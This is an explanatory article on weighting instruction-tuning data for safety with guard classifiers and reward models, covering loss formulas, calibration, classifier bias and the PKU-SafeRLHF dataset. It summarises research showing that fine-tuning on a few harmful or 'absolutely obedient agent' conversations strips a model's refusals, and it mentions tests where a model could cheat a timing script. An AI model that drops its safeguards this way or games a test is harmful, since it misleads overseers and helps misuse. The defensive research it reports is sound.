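# Weighting instruction-tuning data for safety with classifiers and preference models

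## How training pairs shape a model's safety

Instruction tuning trains a language model, which at first only continues text, to answer requests as an assistant. Each training pair consists of an instruction, such as a request to explain how vaccines work, and an answer for the model to learn. A large dataset almost always contains some answers that an assistant should not repeat, such as help with fraud or weapons. Developers can delete those pairs, or they can keep every pair and give each one a weight, a number that sets how strongly the model learns from it.

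Weighting for safety means setting each training pair's weight by how harmful the pair is. Safety classifiers, which estimate whether a text breaks a written policy, and preference models, which learn from human comparisons of answers to grade new ones, can both supply the scores. There is no standard method. Much published safety work deletes harmful pairs or shrinks their weights towards zero, while much of the work on negative weights, which push a model away from an answer, comes from other kinds of training.

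### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues this task on pairs of prompts and answers. Many developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning (RL). *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the answers. SFT uses answers that somebody supplies, while RL updates the model from its own outputs according to a reward.

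Training lowers a number called the loss. In SFT, the loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, given the instruction. Since the model produces the answer one token at a time, this loss equals the sum of the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens, and *PriFT* (2026) writes it in this form.

The answer "No, never" to the instruction "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" splits into three tokens: "No", the comma and "never". Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.5, the comma 0.8 after "No", and "never" 0.25 after both. The whole answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and with natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the answer's probability rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the answer's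 probability is 1. More than half of the original loss came from "never", the least likely token, and training pushes hardest to raise its probability.

Conventional instruction tuning sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, as *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes. The model receives the request as context but is trained to produce only the reply. A dangerous request paired with a good refusal is therefore safe training data, and a screen that checks only instructions will misjudge it as unsafe.

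### The weighted loss

Ordinary SFT counts all pairs alike. The weighted version multiplies each pair's term by its own number:

L = −Σ w_i log π(y_i | x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th instruction, y_i its answer, π(y_i | x_i) the probability the model gives to that answer, and w_i the weight. Multiplying the pair's loss by w_i also multiplies its gradient with respect to the model's parameters by w_i. For an answer whose unweighted loss is 2.30, as in the example, four choices of weight give the following results.

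| Weight | Term in the loss | Effect of lowering the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | Raises the answer's probability, as in ordinary SFT |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | Raises it with a quarter of the pull |
| 0 | 0 | None; the result is the same as deleting the pair |
| −0.25 | −0.58 | Lowers the answer's probability |

The effect of a positive weight depends mainly on how large it is relative to the weights of other pairs. If every pair in the dataset had a weight of 0.25, training would be ordinary SFT with smaller steps.

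The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a released language model whose developers gave each training pair a weight above 0 and at most 1. They based the weights on quality, without considering safety, so that they could use weaker examples without letting them dominate.

The same formula can also take negative weights. *RIFT* (2026), a method for learning from mixed-quality answers, treats plain SFT as the case in which every weight is the same positive number, and uses negative rewards to suppress answers. A positively weighted loss term reaches its minimum when the answer's probability reaches one, but a negatively weighted term falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. A negative weight also does not specify which other text should become more likely as the bad answer becomes less likely.

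### Four treatments of a bad pair

Suppose a dataset contains a request for a phishing email, and the answer is a competent phishing email.

The developer can remove the pair, so that the model never trains on that answer. Its response to phishing requests then depends on pretraining and the remaining pairs. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, dropping bad examples keeps the training objective bounded, which protects the model from collapse, but also discards whatever they could have taught. The paper focuses on hard problems with few correct answers, and it is unclear whether dropping harmful content has the same drawback.

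Giving a training pair a smaller weight keeps it in the data but reduces its effect on the model. This is an odd choice for a pair whose answer is a phishing email, because any weight above zero still trains the model to write one. A small weight makes more sense when the developer doubts the harmfulness score, or when the answer is useful but carries some risk.

A negative weight trains the model to make the answer less likely. It is the only one of the four treatments that uses the bad text itself to teach the model what to avoid, but it also leaves the loss with no lower bound.

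Finally, the developer can keep the request and write a new answer, with a weight of 1. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does this at scale. The researchers gave harmful prompts to an instruction-tuned model and told it to analyse how and why each one was harmful. The resulting answers explain the harm and redirect the user, and they vary more in wording than stock refusals do. The researchers removed empty and malformed answers and audited samples from each category of harm, rather than assuming the answers were safe. Replacement takes more work than the other treatments because every bad pair needs a good answer and somebody has to check it.

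Removing training examples can also have a different effect from replacing their answers. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), swapping in another model's answers on a small set of prompts removed an unwanted trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

### How much the pairs matter

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to fine-tuning data with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models that already refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small sets of training pairs. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The percentages below are the share of replies with the worst grade.

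Fine-tuning on ten harmful pairs, repeated five times, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With a hundred pairs, it reached 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-pair run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 and took five parameter updates on Llama-2. None of the training pairs appeared in the test. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the team interpreted this as the removal of guardrails. The models complied with kinds of request that the fine-tuning had never covered, which suggests that they already had the ability. On that reading, a harmful pair does damage mainly by showing the model an example of compliance, whatever facts the pair contains.

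Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations with no toxic content that trained the model to take on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". The share of worst-graded replies rose to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Even ordinary data did some harm. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar set, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Adding safe demonstrations to the mixture reduced the harm in every case but never eliminated it.

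Fine-tuning on general instruction data can make newer models less safe too. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Alpaca pairs. The share of harmful requests it complied with on HarmBench, a standard test set, rose from 3.5% to 18.5%, averaged over three random draws. With Dolly, it rose to 51.0%. The effect varies, however, and the same Alpaca fine-tuning made the older Llama 3 slightly safer on a different test, where its rate fell from 8.6% to 6.6%.

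The ten-pair result may not carry over to weighting, because the model was trained on those ten pairs alone, after its safety training, with no good pairs to counteract them. Ten harmful pairs among a million good ones would have much less influence. The experiment shows that a finished model's refusals are easy to undo, but not how much a few harmful pairs matter in a large mixture.

### How much comes from supervised fine-tuning

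Weighting SFT data carefully is worthwhile only if what the model learns from it lasts through later training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026 by Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives evidence that it does in the company's own models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the remaining training stages, including RL.

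The comparison covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts and over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. It also covered choices in single-prompt dilemmas, signs that the model detected it was being tested, and a coding task in which the model could cheat a timing script. It included ODCV, a published benchmark, and replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, which automated graders searched for unwanted behaviour.

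The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across these tests, though the team had expected them to differ. The team concluded that most of the safety-relevant properties it studied come from pretraining and SFT together. It declined to extend this claim to other model families and warned that future Gemini models may differ.

One reader of the post also asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. The comparison cannot show this, because both models share both stages. Another suggested that Gemini's safety RL may be weak, in which case a laboratory with a stronger RL stage would get different results. RL may also affect models indirectly. Google DeepMind found in its follow-up that students pick up some traits from the teacher model that writes their SFT answers, and pointed out that a teacher could have learned a behaviour through RL.

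There is partial evidence on pretraining from one open model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers release a checkpoint from each training stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested these checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the ordinary assistant version, the rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers, and was 3.9% after the final RL stage. Nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. The version trained to reason at length followed a similar path, with a rate of 8.9% after SFT and 7.6% at the end.

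RL can still change a model's safety substantially without prior SFT. One OLMo variant that went straight from pretraining to RL on general tasks gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, more often than the pretrained model. Latif and colleagues compared released checkpoints whose data and objectives differ, so their figures show where the changes appeared, but the causes remain uncertain.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from controlled training of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It tracked the stances that models take on contested topics such as immigration, rather than whether they refuse harmful requests. SFT set those stances early, and standard preference training afterwards rarely changed them, largely because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. When the team built preference data with a clear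 contrast in values, training on it did change the models' stances. What SFT teaches therefore tends to persist because later training seldom gives a strong signal to change it, and a developer who changes the later data could undo it.

### Two settings

The discussion above of choosing weights assumes that the developer curates its own data. Such a developer can read every pair, knows the model's purpose, and can apply any of the four treatments. Most of the bad pairs it finds were included by accident.

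A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a weaker position, because the customer writes the pairs and may want to hide their effect. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4-class models on its Azure cloud, describes two checks. Before training, Azure scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any material exceeds a set severity. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model on 13 categories, with a pass mark for each. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines may monitor customers' content but has no obligation to do so.

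OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations new to it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Testing the finished model matters because a scan of the data can miss much of what is harmful. When Qi and colleagues ran their hundred harmful answers through three moderation tools from 2023, OpenAI's flagged 21% and the best flagged 27%. GPT-4, given a grading prompt, flagged all hundred but none of the ten "obedient agent" conversations.

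Scans also wrongly reject data that developers need. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported a training job that failed because of 70 instances of violent content. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier. A developer working on its own data could have kept them at full weight because it would have known their purpose.

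## How a safety classifier scores a pair

A safety classifier gives the developer a first estimate of how harmful each pair is. Most current classifiers are language models fine-tuned to read a written policy and a conversation and then output a verdict. They are also called guard models because they are mainly used to screen live conversations, but they can screen training data too.

### From policy to score

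Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, can judge the phishing pair from the previous section. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its input contains the task, a list of harm categories, the conversation, and a request to judge only the last message from one side. The 14 default categories include violent crimes, hate and self-harm. The phishing email belongs under non-violent crimes, whose description mentions fraud and scams.

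The developer scores the instruction by giving it to the classifier alone, and scores the answer by giving the classifier both, because the instruction supplies context. The classifier writes "safe" for a harmless message. For the phishing email, it should write "unsafe" and, on a second line, S2, the code for non-violent crimes.

The category descriptions define what counts as a violation, and the default ones may not suit training data. One default category forbids specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so even a sound answer about drug interactions violates it. A developer who wants such answers can rewrite or drop that category, since the list is ordinary text in the prompt.

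A one-word verdict is too coarse for setting weights, but the classifier computes numbers before it writes the word. Like any language model, it gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits of the two verdict words into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

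If "unsafe" has a logit of 4 and "safe" a logit of 1, the score is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95. In Meta's model card for an earlier version, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the score also comes from the probability of the first token and is then compared with a threshold. Some software, such as Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* wrapper, returns the verdict and the category codes but not the score, so a developer who wants graded weights has to read the token probabilities directly.

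The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text breaks the policy, not how severe the violation would be. A plain insult can score 0.99 while a subtly dangerous answer about explosives scores 0.6.

### What current classifiers report

*PGuard* (November 2026), a paper on a new guard model, still included Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among its baselines. Unlike these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in policy.

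| Classifier | Verdict | Other output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Safe or unsafe | Codes of the violated categories |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Harm category; whether the answer is a refusal |
| WildGuard | Harmful or not | Whether the answer is a refusal |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whether the text violates the policy supplied | Written reasoning |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines a text as "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications would classify it differently. Few ready-made examples existed, so the team used classifiers to find them. It had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples shifts a classifier's borderline, and that doubling the safe share made one classifier more permissive. The team split its data in half and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by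 varying this mix. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example "controversial" if the two labels differed. The label therefore identifies texts near the borderline, whether or not they are educational.

Users can count texts that Qwen3Guard labels controversial as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on the test's labeling policy. Qwen Team reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts caught. On the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A streaming version scores an answer token by token, which can help when only part of it is harmful.

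With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes the policy and supplies it with each text. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the model puts the policy in the system message, and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. The model reasons before it gives this verdict, so the probability of the final word likely adds little information beyond the verdict.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies to each text and counted the text as correct only if every label was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of texts right, and GPT-5 Thinking got 43.2%. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard takes a lot of compute to run. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts to send to a similar internal model. A developer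 with millions of pairs could likewise use gpt-oss-safeguard only for doubtful cases.

### Why the instruction and the answer need separate scores

The classifier scores the instruction and the answer separately. The answer's score shows whether the model should learn that answer, and the instruction's score shows what situation the answer responds to. A single score for the whole pair would make a refusal to write a phishing email look almost as bad as the email itself, because both pairs contain the same request.

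Even when a classifier is asked to judge only the answer, the prompt can affect its verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and answers. In a training set, classifiers would make this error on refusals and careful answers to dangerous requests, which are valuable safety data.

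### Four types of pair

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) used WildGuard to sort the pairs in a public safety dataset by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it.

| Type | Instruction | Answer | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Harmful | Refusal | Declines to outline how to steal from Starbucks |
| T2 | Harmful | Safe answer that complies | Lists religious practices that many people consider intolerable |
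| T3 | Safe | Unnecessary refusal | Asked to research Kentucky's robbery laws, replies that robbery is a serious crime |
| T4 | Safe | Safe answer that complies | Offers to help with cooking |

No type covers pairs with harmful answers, because the dataset contains only answers written to be safe. The phishing request, if answered with a phishing email, would get the same two labels as the list of religious practices: harmful instruction, no refusal. Only a harm score for the answer would distinguish the two pairs. The labels are also rough, since the request to research religious customs is hardly harmful but is labeled that way.

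Pham and colleagues tested which type of pair best protects a model's safety during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday pairs from Alpaca, adding 50 pairs of a single type in each run. A reward model graded the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Across ten random draws, refusals of harmful instructions consistently reduced harm the most, and helpfulness stayed stable.

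Further runs varied the number of safety pairs and how the team chose them. The average harm score was 2.37 without any safety pairs. It fell by 41%, to 1.39, with 100 refusals chosen for their similarity to labelled examples of each kind of harm. It was 1.84 with 100 safety pairs picked at random. The paper's abstract attributes the 41% reduction to 0.05% additional data, but 100 pairs added to 20,000 is 0.5%.

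The size of the advantage is uncertain. The score of 1.39 comes from a single run, and the same selection method scored slightly worse with 150 pairs, at 1.44. With 1,000 pairs, its lead over random selection almost disappeared (0.52 against 0.57), and adding more pairs also increased over-refusal. The team added pairs rather than reweighting them, but its results are a reason to keep refusals of harmful requests at full weight.

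### Calibration

A developer who turns scores directly into weights needs to know whether the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. If a classifier is 95% confident on average in one band but right only 80% of the time, that band has a gap of 15 points.

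In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Every model's average error was above 10 points on both instructions and answers. The models tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Newer classifiers are not clearly better. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported average errors over seven test sets of 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3, 10.9 for WildGuard, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. The error also depends heavily on the data. Llama Guard 3's error was 2.5 points on one set of answers and 26.6 on another.

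Qwen3Guard had the worst calibration of these four, yet it was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. Good ranking is enough for removing the worst 1% of pairs, but calibration matters when the score is used to calculate a pair's weight.

In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts cut their calibration error by 35–40% on the BeaverTails test set, though 23 to 29 points of error remained. Temperature scaling, which takes less computation, divides the logits by a constant fitted to labelled examples. Dividing by 2 turns the logits of 4 and 1 in the earlier example into 2 and 0.5, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Scaling doesn't change how the pairs rank. Liu and colleagues found that this method worked best on answers.

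### Why most flags can be wrong

The labelled examples should come from the developer's own data, because harmful pairs are usually much rarer there than in a benchmark. Suppose 1% of 100,000 pairs are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful pairs and 1,980 harmless ones, so about 31% of its flags are correct.

On Meta's internal English test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless pairs, it would flag 931 harmful pairs and 3,960 harmless ones, so only 19% of its flags would be right. In Meta's test, 94.7% of its flags were right, but the published rates imply that about 43% of the answers there were harmful, compared with 1% in this dataset.

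False flags are also more common on sensitive subjects. Lek and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, Qwen3Guard 20%, Llama Guard 4 7% and Llama Guard 3 5%. So the 1,980 wrongly flagged pairs in the example would probably include many explanations about safety, medicine and history.

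If the developer removes every flagged pair, they lose 2% of the good data by mistake. Giving all the flagged pairs negative weights instead trains the model to avoid 1,980 good answers.

Let p be the probability that a flagged pair is harmful. Removing the pair is better than keeping it when p > b / (b + h), where h is the harm from training on a harmful pair and b is the benefit from training on a harmless one. A negative weight is better than removal when p > k / (k + g), where, compared with removal, g is the extra gain from pushing the model away from a harmful answer and k is the extra damage from pushing it away from a harmless one.

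If h is nine times b, removal is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1. If k is nine times g, a negative weight is worthwhile only once p exceeds 0.9. At the 31% from the example, only removal would be worthwhile. These ratios are invented, but g is probably small because removal already prevents the model from learning the harmful answer, so a negative weight needs a higher threshold than removal.

The developer can set two thresholds on the same score. Suppose the higher one catches 60% of the harmful pairs and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It flags 600 harmful pairs and about 50 harmless ones, so 92% of the pairs it flags are harmful. The developer could give these pairs a negative weight and remove the pairs that score between the two thresholds.

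Raising the threshold only helps if wrong flags score lower than right ones, and overconfident classifiers give some wrong flags scores near the maximum. Requiring a second classifier to agree may also help less than expected. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), four language models labeled a hate-speech test set, and all four were wrong about the same text 9.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. It is more reliable to have people read a random sample of the pairs above the higher threshold and count how many are harmful.

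### Errors by language, dialect and identity

Classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, and the largest measured difference is between languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, Qwen Team measured an F1 for WildGuard of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but 74.8 and 43.5 in loose mode, which counts "controversial" text as safe. A developer who keeps "controversial" pairs would therefore probably miss much more harmful text in Arabic than in English.

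The gap also appears when classifiers judge answers. On a second multilingual test, WildGuard's F1 fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 66.4 to 46.8. Qwen3Guard's stayed within about two points. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves testing in other languages to developers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual classifier released in July, attributes such gaps to training that never covered borderline cases between safe and unsafe in those languages.

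A classifier's English results can therefore overstate how well it works in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English, where the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97.3.

A safety test translated from English misses some safety issues, because rules and customs differ between countries. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in 13 language settings, built from 17 regional regulatory sources. Five language models labeled the examples, and only those on which at least four models agreed were kept. Human annotators who spoke each language agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time on average, so some of a classifier's measured errors may be errors in the labels.

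Dialect can cause classifier errors within a single language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the training labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters for pretraining data also remove African American English disproportionately. Removing or negatively weighting instruction-tuning pairs in this dialect could make the finished model worse at handling it.

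*Not Safe for All* (August 2026) audited the text filters in front of image generators. It compared the effect of rewriting prompts in several dialects with that of random typos of similar size. The typos barely changed the filters' error rates, while dialect grammar changed them substantially, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the errors. Indian English was an exception, with almost no gap. These filters judge short image prompts, so the size of the effect may differ for training pairs.

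Identity terms can change a verdict even when the rest of the sentence is the same. Wang and Song filled 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups and gave the resulting sentences to four general-purpose language models, all of which had balanced accuracy above 95% on the full test. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. In their explanations, these two models often classed the statement about women as personal dislike but the same words about another group as an attack on that group.

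Adding a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Wang and Song did not test dedicated guard models, but gpt-oss-safeguard also relies on a written policy. A developer who uses it could run the same check by swapping the group names in a sample of pairs and comparing the verdicts.

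## How a preference model scores a pair

A preference model, also called a reward model, is trained on people's choices between answers rather than on a written policy. Annotators read an instruction with two answers and mark the better one. After training on many such choices, the model takes an instruction with one answer and outputs a number, which should be higher for the kind of answer people choose.

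### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength, p, and sets the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, writing each strength as e^r allows the score r to take any value, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

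P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5.

Suppose a preference model scores two answers to the question about mixing bleach and ammonia. Answer a warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas and scores 2.0. Answer b recommends the mixture for stubborn stains and scores 0.5. The predicted chance that people prefer a is σ(2.0 − 0.5) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

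The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the annotator chose a, the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the model had the two scores reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with larger updates for comparisons the model gets wrong.

### Why scores from different prompts are hard to compare

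This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 10.5, which doesn't change the gap, the probability or the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss or the ranking of answers to any one prompt. Training could therefore produce scores near 10 for every answer about household chemicals and near −3 for every answer about cooking. A developer who removed the lowest-scoring answers from the whole dataset would then remove mostly answers about cooking.

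In practice, scores shift between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated by people. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a score cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of an older set, HelpSteer, kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2.

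One remedy is to sample several other answers to the same prompt, score them, and subtract their average. Any constant that the model adds to all answers for that prompt also raises the average, so it cancels out. In this invented example, subtraction reverses the order of two pairs:

| Prompt | Score of the pair's answer | Scores of four sampled answers | Average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
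| Mixing bleach and ammonia | 3 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | −2 |
| Lentil soup recipe | −1 | −5, −4, −4, −3 | −4 | 3 |

The bleach answer has a higher raw score than the soup answer, but it is worse than the usual answer to its prompt, while the soup answer is better than the usual answer to its own prompt.

Subtraction can also remove useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. Answers selected by raw score had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting the average score of twelve sampled answers lowered the average helpfulness of the selection for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed the part of the raw scores that reflected this.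 The experiment measured helpfulness rather than harm, and a preliminary fine-tuning test found no difference between models trained on the two selections.

For safety, it matters a great deal which model writes the sampled answers. If that model complies with every phishing request, a phishing email will score about the same as the sampled answers, so its adjusted score will be near zero. If the model refuses, the same email will score well below the sampled answers, provided the reward model prefers refusals to compliance.

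Other remedies change how the reward model is trained. Training on absolute ratings penalises a shifted score directly. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's controlled runs, models that learned each prompt's average rating selected better answers across prompts than models that learned only the differences within a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which constrains how the scores for those prompts relate. Even then, a score is not a probability of harm, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using a reward score as a safety gate.

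Scores from different reward models have no common scale either. Five models scored the same answer about the attractions of Sentosa Island in Singapore at 39.0, 16.5, 11.3, 2.6 and −4.5.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

If annotators choose the "better" of a phishing email and a refusal, each must decide for themselves how much harm outweighs how much help. A preference model trained on those choices produces a score that mixes harm and helpfulness, and a developer cannot separate them afterwards. A low score might mean a dangerous answer or an unhelpful one, and the two need different weights in training.

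PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from a team led at Peking University, keeps the judgements apart. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe 265,000 question-answer pairs built from 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models. Each pair has a safe or unsafe label, and unsafe pairs also have one or more of 19 harm categories, such as cybercrime, drugs and privacy violation, and a severity level:

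| Severity | Meaning | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, limited harm that people can deal with themselves | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups; needs professional or government help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread harm to groups; needs national or international resources | 14% |

These levels record how serious a violation is, which a classifier's confidence does not measure, but they are harder to predict than the basic label. A classifier the team trained on the levels separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy but recognised only 64% of the severe pairs as severe.

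The dataset also contains 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question. Some record a single overall preference, and others record separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, both answers help the user hack a government database, and both are labeled "severe". Annotators judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful. For a request about bribing an official, they judged the answer that recommended a lawyer both more helpful and less harmful.

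GPT-4 proposed labels with reasons, and 28 human annotators revised them. Agreement between pairs of reviewers, including GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality controllers and researchers, ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These figures may overstate how often the annotators would have agreed independently, because they could see GPT-4's suggestions. The remaining disagreement means that a model trained on the labels learns from a fair number of disputed cases.

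Ji and colleagues trained two models on the separate judgements. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss on helpfulness. The cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful, so a higher score is worse, and its loss also includes a term for each answer's safety label:

−log σ(s × C)

Here C is the answer's cost, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. This term trains the model to give harmful answers costs above zero and harmless answers costs below zero. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. Their label terms add up to 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the label terms now add up to 0.01 + 2.13 = 2.14. An ordinary reward model can add a constant to all its scores without changing its loss, but here the shift raises the loss, which makes costs easier to compare across prompts.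 When people graded the safety of answers, the cost model's zero fell close to their border between safe and unsafe.

The team used the two models to compare other language models and to train new ones by reinforcement learning, raising reward while limiting cost. Starting from three models, it compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the single overall preference. The new method raised the share of harmlessness comparisons won against the starting model from 88.6% to 94.0% for one model, from 86.8% to 92.5% for another, and only from 86.1% to 86.5% for the third. Helpfulness improved for all three. The training algorithm changed along with the data, so separate labels may not account for all of the improvement.

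None of these applications involves weighting SFT data, though researchers have used a cost model as a baseline for finding risky training pairs. To weight the data, a developer still needs a rule for combining the two scores.

### Reward models on ordinary fine-tuning data

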